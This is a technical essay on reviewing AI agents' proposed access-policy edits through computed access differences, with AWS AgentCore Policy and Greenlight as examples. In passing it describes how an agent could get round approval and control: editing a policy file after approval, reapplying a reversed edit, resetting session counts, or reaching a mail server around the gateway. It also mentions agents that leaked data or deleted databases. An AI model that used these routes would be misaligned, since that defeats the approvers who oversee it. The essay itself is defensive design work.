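The program has to read the rules itself because an agent could supply an outdated or altered copy. If that copy already included the new access, the program would find no difference.

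The search for indirect access should start from the agent as well as from the principals the edit affects. An agent often has permission to change the code of the program it is repairing, which lets it use any access the program gains.

Saving the edit matters because a command may not contain the new policy. With AWS's command-line tool, a command can refer to a file that holds the policy, and the agent could change that file after approval. The intercepting program therefore has to save the file's contents and apply the saved copy, instead of letting the agent run the command again.

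Agents also work quickly, so small grants can add up within a single task. The program can compare each edit with the rules at the start of the task as well as with the current rules, so the approver sees how much access the whole task has added.

### A repair to a report job

The following example is illustrative. A company's report job fails every night because the exchange rates it reads have moved from a folder called rates/ to one called finance-rates/. The job gets its access from a policy named report-readers. An agent repairing the job proposes an edit to that policy, which an approval prompt could present in four ways:

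| Form | What the approver reads | Programs mentioned | Folders mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw command | `aws iam create-policy-version --policy-arn arn:aws:iam::111122223333:policy/report-readers --policy-document file://fix.json --set-as-default` | None | None |
| Text diff | `- allow read rates/*` <br> `+ allow read finance*` | None | One, and a pattern |
| Agent's explanation | The exchange rates have moved to a new folder. I updated the read permission so that the report job can find them. | One | One |
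| Computed difference | Six programs gain access to finance-rates/ and finance-forecasts/, and five of them also gain finance-payroll/. All six lose rates/. | Six | Four |

The command leaves out the new rule, which is in the file fix.json. The text diff shows one changed line, and the new pattern looks like a shorter way of writing the new folder's name. The agent's explanation is true. But six programs hold the report-readers policy, and four folders have names that begin with "finance":

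| Folder | Programs that can read it now | Programs that could read it after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| rates/ | 6 | 0 |
| finance-rates/ | 0 | 6 |
| finance-forecasts/ | 0 | 6 |
| finance-payroll/ | 1 | 6 |
| finance-audit/ | 0 | 0 |

One of the six, the payroll program, can already read the payroll folder through a policy of its own. Nobody gains the audit folder because an organization-wide policy denies it to all programs. For a program *p* that holds the report-readers policy and a folder *f*, the grant is therefore

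*f starts with "finance", and f is not finance-audit/, and not (p is the payroll program and f is finance-payroll/)*.

If each pairing of a program with a folder counts as one permission, the edit grants 17 (6 + 6 + 5) and revokes 6. The repair needs only one of the 17, which lets the report job read finance-rates/.

The search for indirect access also finds forty analysts, who can change the code of the dashboard program (one of the six), and the agent, which can change the code of the report job. The edit would let all of them get a program to copy the payroll files, though none of them could previously read any of the "finance" folders.

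The revocation would cause trouble too. The rates/ folder still holds exchange rates from before 2026, and replaying the last 90 days of requests shows that a tax program, another of the six, reads them every week. An approval prompt could put all this in a few lines:

```
GRANTED    6 programs can read finance-rates/ and finance-forecasts/.
           5 of them can also read finance-payroll/, which they could not before.
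           All 6 can read later folders whose names begin with "finance",
           unless another rule denies it.
REVOKED    The 6 programs can no longer read rates/. The tax program still uses it.
INDIRECT   40 analysts could read the 3 folders by changing the dashboard program.
           The agent could read them by changing the report job.
EXAMPLE    The dashboard program reads finance-payroll/2026-11.csv.
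           Before: denied. After: allowed.
COMPARED   report-readers, old and new, with all other policies that apply to
           the 6 programs and these folders.
AGENT'S    "The exchange rates have moved to a new folder. I updated the read
REASON     permission so that the report job can find them."
```

An approver who reads this would probably reject the edit and ask for a narrower one. The agent could leave report-readers unchanged and add "allow read finance-rates/\*" to the report job's own policy. A new comparison would show that only the report job gains read access to one folder and nobody loses access. The agent could still read the exchange rates through the job, but it may need them to test the repair.

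Some direct evidence suggests that people review changes better with a computed description. Vatsa and colleagues ran a user study of PolicySummarizer, their tool that checks a model's summary of a policy against the exact result. On the hardest part of the task, accuracy in reviewing policy changes rose from 39% to 93%. Participants also reported less mental effort, and 88% preferred the tool to reading the raw policy. The gain in accuracy is far larger than the gain from showing effective permissions in the Windows experiments. But it applies to only one part of one task, and the study doesn't show how well people would review changes when given an agent's explanation.

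### How often model-written policies are wrong

Agents write whole policies as well as edits, and solvers have made it possible to measure how often the results are correct. Vatsa, Patel and Eiers (2025), in *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models*, gave the model GPT-4 three kinds of instructions for writing AWS policies:

| Instructions | Policies | Result |
|---|---|---|
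| A list of 35 to 180 requests to allow or deny | 100 | On average, the policy gave the right answer for 83.82% of the listed requests |
| A loose description in ordinary English | 47 | Most policies were incomparable to the intended one |
| A description in a fixed, database-like syntax | 47 | The policy was more precise in the majority of cases |

All the policies written from lists were valid AWS policies and would have passed a syntax check, but they got about one request in six wrong. Policies written from loose descriptions tended to be too broad, which Vatsa and colleagues attribute to the imprecise wording. Most also denied something they should have allowed.

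Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4, but their policies can still be valid without being correct. *Reparo* (2026) had models write policies based on evidence from software projects, then compared the policies' decisions with independently generated expected answers. After automatic repair, Cedar's validator accepted all 887 policies from one of the models, but across the models, the Cedar policies' decisions matched the expected answers only 82.0% to 86.5% of the time. The range was 98.2% to 99.6% for OpenFGA and 76.3% to 80.2% for Rego, two other policy languages. Agreement was lower in languages whose decisions depend on more conditions. Some mismatches may be due to errors in the expected answers rather than in the policies.

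Solver feedback helps a great deal when the solver has something definite to check against. AutoCedar, the system that checks each draft against approved floors and ceilings, shows how much different kinds of feedback contribute. Vatsa and colleagues gave the model GPT-5.5 the same 100 tasks under four conditions:

| What the model received | Tasks with a policy that passed |
|---|---|
| The requirements and the policy vocabulary, one attempt | 85 |
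| The same, plus the formal target, one attempt | 84 |
| Ordinary solver feedback, repeated attempts | 94 |
| AutoCedar's feedback, including whether to loosen or tighten, repeated attempts | 100 |

Showing the model the formal target didn't raise the number of passes, but it reduced the average number of violations per task from 15.58 to 0.27.

Passing the solver's checks doesn't guarantee the intended access. In the test with 200 reference policies, 197 of AutoCedar's policies passed all its checks, but 19 of those were not equivalent to the reference. They satisfied a target that either missed part of the requirement or left the model free to choose. Vatsa and colleagues state that the policy matches what the organization wants only to the extent that the target does.

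The choice of vocabulary caused larger errors. In a test based on a healthcare system's requirements, a model writing the policy directly used generic resources and broad actions, which left out distinctions that the rules depended on. Its vocabulary could express 189 of the 208 test requests, slightly more than AutoCedar's 181, but its policy decided only 51 of them correctly, compared with AutoCedar's 179.

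Training may help models write policies with fewer errors. *RAISE* (2026) found that even frontier models have difficulty writing a correct Cedar policy in one attempt, and it trained a model with rewards for policies that pass verification. With a better-trained model, an approver who wants to know what a particular edit grants still needs a comparison of the old and new rules.

### What Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy checks

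Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents, has a policy feature that already performs the first step of the procedure. The feature became available to all customers in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A gateway intercepts each tool call that an agent makes through it, evaluates the call against Cedar policies, and blocks any call that no policy allows.

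In Cedar's terms, the user is the principal, the tool is the action, the gateway is the resource, and the values the agent sends to the tool are part of the conditions. For example, a policy can let an agent process refunds for a user named "refund-agent" if the amount is less than $500. The user's identity comes from a signed login token, so the model can't alter it. The model supplies the amount, but the gateway blocks a request for $5,000. When an agent requests a list of available tools, the gateway leaves out any that the policies would always deny.

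AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains that administrators can write an agent's access rules in Cedar or in plain English. A language model translates the English into Cedar. One check then confirms that the policy refers only to tools and inputs that exist, and another uses Cedar Analysis, AWS's solver-based toolkit, to look for logical errors. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* warns against ambiguous phrases such as "when A or B and C".

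Each generated policy comes with the part of the English text it covers and a list of findings. AWS's *list_policy_generation_assets* lists seven types of finding. Three mark the policy as valid, invalid or impossible to translate. The other four warn that it allows everything, allows nothing, denies everything or denies nothing.

When somebody creates or changes a policy directly, the analysis also checks how that policy interacts with all the others already in the same policy engine, according to AWS's *Policy create and update*. For example, it can catch a rule that allows Gold customers refunds below $100 but has no effect because another rule denies them all refunds below $500. By default, AWS rejects a policy if the analysis finds any problem. AWS's *CreatePolicy* describes a setting that ignores the findings and another that logs what a policy would decide without enforcing it.

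These checks flag rules that are probably mistakes in themselves, but they don't report what an edit changes. Suppose an administrator raises the refund limit from $500 to $50,000. None of the four warnings would apply, because the new rule allows some refunds, refuses others, and refers to a real tool.

Cedar Analysis can detect such a change, because it can compare two sets of policies. AWS demonstrates this on a rule about discounts, shown here in simplified notation:

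```
  allow   bulk discount   if the order is for at least 50 items
- unless  the order includes a limited edition
+ unless  the order includes a limited edition and is for more than 200 items
```

The edit allows more discounts, although the condition it adds makes it look stricter. The condition narrows an exception, so an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount. Cedar Analysis returns "more permissive" for discounts and "equivalent" for refunds, which the edit doesn't affect. AWS offers this comparison in a separate command-line tool, so a team that wants it before each change has to add it to its own process. The tool also returns only a verdict for each action, without an example like the 73-item order, which makes the change easy to understand.

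### Tying an approval to one action

Another AgentCore feature could support the last step of the procedure, applying exactly what the approver saw. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes rules that depend on earlier events in the same session. The rules are written in Dogwood, a language that extends Cedar. In one example, an agent can sell shares only with an approval from the previous hour for the same stock and number of shares.

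A similar rule could require that a policy edit match an approved one. As written, the rule for shares doesn't use up the approval, so an identical second sale within the hour would also pass. Under a policy rule that worked the same way, if an administrator noticed a problem and reversed an edit, the agent could apply it again without asking. Limiting how many times the action can run in a session would close this gap within that session. The caller chooses the session's identifier and could reset the count by starting a new session, but the old approval wouldn't carry over, so the agent would need another one.

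The rule also accepts whatever the approval tool returns. It does not require that a person gave the approval or saw an access difference first. The company has to build the approval tool so that only a person can answer it.

### What the approval prompt shows

AWS's AgentCore Policy relies mainly on rules that people write in advance, and its documentation describes no approval prompt that shows how a change would alter access. AWS argues that human approval will always have a role in critical operations, but that using it as the main control limits what agents can do on their own and can lead to approval fatigue, in which people approve requests without reading them.

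Rules written in advance can reduce the number of approval prompts, leaving reviewers more time for the rest. A company could let an agent read files and run tests freely, deny it a few actions outright, and send the actions in the first table of this section to a person, along with the computed difference in access. Changes to the gateway's policies need the same review, because whoever can edit those policies decides what the agent may do without asking.

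A company choosing an agent product can test the product's approval prompt with a harmless version of the payroll example. The company sets up a shared policy and some dummy folders, asks the agent to repair a program, and checks whether the prompt mentions the other programs that would gain access. A prompt that shows only the command, the changed line or the agent's explanation would fail this test.

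## Agent actions that an access comparison cannot describe

An AI agent can do serious damage without changing anyone's access. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, mentions agents that leaked customer data, deleted important databases or took them offline. An agent that already has permission to read the data or manage the database can do all of this, and an access preview would show no change.

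### Three conditions for an access preview

An access preview can fully describe an action only under three conditions:

1. **The rules have a precise meaning.** A program can determine from the rules whether they allow a given request.
2. **A program can read the current state.** For a policy edit, this means every policy that applies, along with facts such as who belongs to which group.
3. **Allowed and refused requests capture the whole effect.** Once an approver knows which requests will get a different answer, there is nothing more to learn about what the action does.

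An edit to an AWS or Cedar policy meets all three if the analyst can see every layer of rules. Other common agent actions fail the third condition, and some fail the others too:

| Action | Precise meaning? | Readable current state? | Do allowed and refused requests capture the effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a shell command | Yes for a simple command, but not for one that runs an unknown script | Partly, since the result can depend on remote servers | No, because the command can do anything the agent's account can do |
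| Deploy new code | Yes, but no tool can predict what every program will do | Partly, since the code may depend on data that arrives later | No, because the program can use its old permissions in new ways |
| Copy data to a place others can read | Yes | Usually | No, because the permission to read that place already existed |
| Send a secret | Yes for a password, but not for a trade secret | Only if the program recognizes the secret | No, because the rules stay the same while the recipient learns something |
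| Delete data with permissions already held | Yes | Usually, including whether backups exist | No, because the same requests stay allowed but the data is gone |

Some of these actions could have a different kind of preview. Suppose 12 people can read a salary file, and an agent copies it to a folder that all 400 employees can read. The rules allowed employees to read anything in that folder before the copy, so the access difference is empty. But a program could compare the readers of the two places:

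*people who gain the contents* = readers of the copy − readers of the original

If the 12 are employees, the answer is 388 people. This calculation works when the agent copies a whole file. If the agent adds a paragraph about salaries to a shared report, the program would first have to recognize where the information came from.

A preview of a deletion could list the files, check for backups and use recorded requests to show who has read them lately. For a leaked password, a preview could list everything the password's account can do. Shell commands and new code are the hardest to preview, since no program can determine in general what another program will do.

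### Harmful actions with an empty difference

If an action leaves every rule unchanged, *New* and *Old* are the same set of requests, so *granted* and *revoked* are both empty. This is true of every such action, however harmful:

| | Access stays the same | Access changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless** | The agent reads a price list | The agent lets a report job read exchange rates |
| **Harmful** | The agent deletes the customer database | The agent lets strangers read the payroll |

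An access comparison can tell the two columns apart, but an approver also needs to tell the rows apart.

Checking an agent's permissions doesn't help much in judging whether an action does harm. Somebody may have given the agent permission to delete records so that it could clear out old test data, but the same permission covers real customers' records. Whether a deletion does harm depends on which records the agent picks, whether a copy exists and whether anyone asked for the deletion.

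Access previews are useful earlier, when somebody proposes giving the agent that permission. The preview would show that the agent could delete every customer record, and the approver could limit the permission to the test data. The agent then couldn't delete the real records directly, whatever it decided to do.

### AWS Greenlight and sequences of tool calls

Narrow permissions are not always enough, because an agent can combine two that it needs. For example, a customer-service agent may need to read customer records and send emails to outside addresses. Each permission is reasonable, but together they let the agent email the records to a stranger.

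A company could forbid that combination with a rule about order, under which the agent can't email an outside address after it has read a customer record. Testing such a rule case by case is hopeless. With 10 tools and six calls, there are already a million possible sequences (10⁶). A solver can do better because only one fact about the past matters here:

| Has the agent read a customer record? | Next call | Answer | Has it read a record afterwards? |
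|---|---|---|---|
| No | Email an outside address | allowed | No |
| No | Read a customer record | allowed | Yes |
| Yes | Read another record | allowed | Yes |
| Yes | Email an outside address | refused | Yes |

Other tools leave the answer in the last column unchanged. These four cases therefore cover sequences of any length.

Temporal logic is a notation that expresses rules of this kind using operators such as "always" and "eventually". In Software Engineering Daily's *Formal Methods as Agent Guardrails* (2026), Byron Cook, who founded AWS's automated reasoning group, discusses using it to specify what agents may do.

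AWS Greenlight, which AWS released in preview on December 1, 2026, applies automated reasoning to agents' tool calls. Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, describes how it works:

1. Greenlight blocks every tool and network destination until a team allows it.
2. A language model drafts rules from materials the team selects, such as procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls.
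3. Automated reasoning flags rules that conflict and paths to resources outside the agent's approved access.
4. The team reviews the rules. For a proposed change, it can see which scenarios and recorded calls the change would block.
5. Greenlight sends the approved rules to the AgentCore gateway or to Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for agents. Either one enforces the rules outside the agent, so the agent can't alter them.

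According to Millward (2026), in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*, Greenlight's analysis also looks for combinations of access that could allow an unintended action. The analyst Frank Dickson considers this one of the service's real additions, because AgentCore Policy and a Microsoft toolkit already enforced rules outside the agent. In CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), a Chinese trade report, Dickson explains that before a rule takes effect, the solver checks every order in which an agent could call its tools for one that breaks the rule.

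That search resembles the search for indirect access, with tool calls as the steps. It is a good reason to extend the method, because Greenlight could find a two-step leak even though the access difference is empty.

Meijer, a computer scientist, would go further and let no agent action run until a program has proved it safe. In Meijer's design, the agent submits its plan, and an SMT solver checks it against the company's rules. An approver could then see the whole task before it begins. But agents often change their plans when a step fails, so each new plan would need another check.

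The exact comparison from earlier could also be useful for edits to rules like these. Let *Old* and *New* now be sets of allowed sequences instead of single requests. If somebody adds the exception "unless the address belongs to a partner company", the solver could return this witness:

```
1. The agent reads a customer record.
2. The agent emails a partner company.
Before: step 2 refused. After: both steps allowed.
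```

A list of the calls that this edit would block, like the one in step 4, would be empty because the exception only allows more. The team would also need a list of newly allowed sequences.

### Can anyone be sure of the translation?

An ordinary access preview starts from a policy that a computer can already interpret, but Greenlight often starts from informal English that has to be translated into logic. The computer scientist André Platzer objects that nobody can be sure the translation is correct.

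An example from AWS shows why this matters. An airline handles 100,000 rebookings a day, so an error rate of 1% could strand 1,000 travelers. According to Faye (2026), in *AWS executives*, Greenlight suggested a rule against stranding any passenger and then proved that it would always hold. But "stranded" could mean several things:

| A passenger is stranded if they have | New flight in three days | Refund and no new flight |
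|---|---|---|
| no booking and no refund | Not stranded | Not stranded |
| no booking | Not stranded | Stranded |
| no booking within 24 hours | Stranded | Stranded |

If the airline has the wrong rule, a solver could correctly prove that an agent never strands anyone in the first sense, even while the agent leaves thousands of people at airports for days.

Mathematicians face the same problem when AI systems translate written proofs into Lean for a computer to check. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that a translation can change a proof's meaning and still pass the check, because Lean checks only the translation. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than any computational problem, including predicting whether a program will ever stop.

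Some translations are still reliable despite that result. "Refuse refunds above $500" leaves little room for error, and a manager could check the formal version in a minute. An instruction to use good judgment with upset customers is at the other extreme. Shashi Bellamkonda, a research director at Infotech, told CBINEWS that a person has to interpret an instruction like that. The rule about stranded passengers falls between the two, and such rules are probably the most dangerous because they sound precise enough that nobody checks them.

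AWS addresses the general problem by helping people review the translation. In a related service, which uses logic to check what language models write, a program translates a company's document into formal rules and variables, and the customer then reviews them, according to AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy*. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026) describes links from the generated rules to the original text, which let a reader compare the two. *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) states that the quality of the results depends on how well the customer has defined the policy.

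AWS also advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy" for this related service. The logical step is exact, so most of the errors presumably come from translating ordinary language into logic. The figure doesn't apply to Greenlight, which checks tool calls, but it suggests that a mathematical method can still give wrong answers when its input is ordinary language.

These features make mistakes easier to find, but Platzer's objection still applies, because a person has to decide whether the rule matches what the company meant. People may do this better with examples than with formulas, since a team that sees "allowed: the passenger's new flight leaves in three days" can notice the problem without knowing any logic.

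The objection applies less to a preview of a policy edit, because the old policy serves as the specification. An agent's behavior usually has no earlier version to compare with, so somebody has to write down what the agent must not do. In *What TLA+ can and can't check*, Wayne (2026) likewise notes that tools for TLA+, a language for modeling software as a series of states, can't verify a property until somebody states it. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification, the model and its assumptions.

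### What a proof about an agent assumes

Even a perfect translation leaves out anything the model doesn't represent. Dickson praises AWS for publishing a page of Greenlight's limits that lists the assumptions behind each kind of result, down to how the analysis rounds numbers. CBINEWS reports several of them:

| The result assumes that | It can fail if |
|---|---|
| Tools correctly report what they did | An identity check returns "verified" for an impostor |
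| The rule or the call supplies the facts that matter | A rule applies to managers, but nothing identifies who is a manager |
| Values are spelled as they are in the rule | A call uses a different spelling of the same value |
| The agent uses the runtime and gateway that the team named | The agent can reach another gateway |

Some checks also end without an answer. As with the other tools, a report has to keep "could not determine" separate from "no violation".

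The last assumption in the table matters most for an agent with a command line. If a company's rules control an agent's email tool but the agent can also run commands that connect to a mail server, the proof about the email tool is correct but does not prevent the leak. Blocking network destinations by default should help, as long as all the agent's traffic goes through the component that enforces the block.

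A gateway can also only refuse an agent's calls, not make the agent act, and better modeling can't remove this limit. It can enforce "never cancel a seat before booking another" by blocking the cancellation, but it can't enforce "every passenger eventually gets a seat", because the flights may be full or the agent may stop working. An agent that did nothing would obey every prohibition without getting any passenger a seat.

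AWS's public statements are less careful than the page of limits that Dickson describes. An AWS director told Millward that Greenlight offers "100 percent enforcement instead of the 99.9 percent enforcement". Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, reports that AWS chief executive Matt Garman explained why the last tenth of a percent matters by saying that an error rate of 0.1% per loop leaves only about a 35% chance of success over 1,000 loops. The figure is closer to 37% (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) if each loop is independent and one error ruins the task.

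But enforcing rules prevents only the errors that break a rule. Suppose the agent recovers whenever the gateway blocks a call:

| Share of errors that would break a written rule | Remaining error rate per loop | Chance of success over 1,000 loops |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 37% |
| One in ten | 0.09% | 41% |
| Nine in ten | 0.01% | 90% |

These shares are illustrative. Greenlight could be very valuable for moving money, where a company can list most of the serious mistakes in advance. It would help much less with an agent that writes code or advises customers.

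### Wording that states the scope

Most of an agent's actions change no access rules, so "no new access" is true of almost everything it does, including deleting the customer database. An approver could easily read the phrase as "safe". If it appears with a green mark beside hundreds of harmless actions, it will look just as reassuring beside the deletion.

The simplest precaution is to leave the access result out when an action isn't an access change. If a product shows one anyway, the wording should say what the program compared:

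| Instead of | Write |
|---|---|
| Safe | This edit grants no new access under the policies compared. |
| No impact | This action changes no access rules. It can still delete any file the agent can already delete. |
| Verified | The agent can't break this rule through this gateway, if its tools report their results correctly. |
| No problems found | The check did not finish. Nobody knows yet whether this edit grants access. |

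A general warning that the preview has limits would probably do little, since a bare alert was ineffective in the study of Facebook privacy settings. It is better to name the damage that this particular action could do. For the deletion, an illustrative prompt might read:

```
ACTION        Delete all 41,200 files in customer-data/.
ACCESS RULES  Unchanged. This comparison does not cover what happens to the files.
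EFFECT        All 41,200 files will be deleted. 1,150 of them have no backup.
LAST USED     The billing program read 300 of the files yesterday.
NOT CHECKED   Whether anyone still needs the files.
AGENT'S       "These files are left over from a test."
REASON
```

The program can compute the effect and look up the last use, but it can't check the agent's reason. *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'* (Matsakis, 2026) suggests a way to handle such claims in software development. The agent records its reasoning and the inputs it relied on, and an ordinary program checks that the inputs are accurate. If an input changes later, the check fails and the agent has to reconsider.

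The agent would have to cite evidence for its claim that the files came from a test, such as the record of the job that created them. A program could confirm that the record exists and covers all 41,200 files, but the approver would still have to decide whether it justifies deleting them.

In CBINEWS, Dickson advises treating every "verified, provided that" result as a list of things to confirm. New rules should first run in a mode that only logs what they would have blocked, and each rule should have a named owner. Until people trust the rules, Dickson would keep a person in charge of any irreversible action. That would include deleting the 1,150 files without a backup, even though the agent already has permission.
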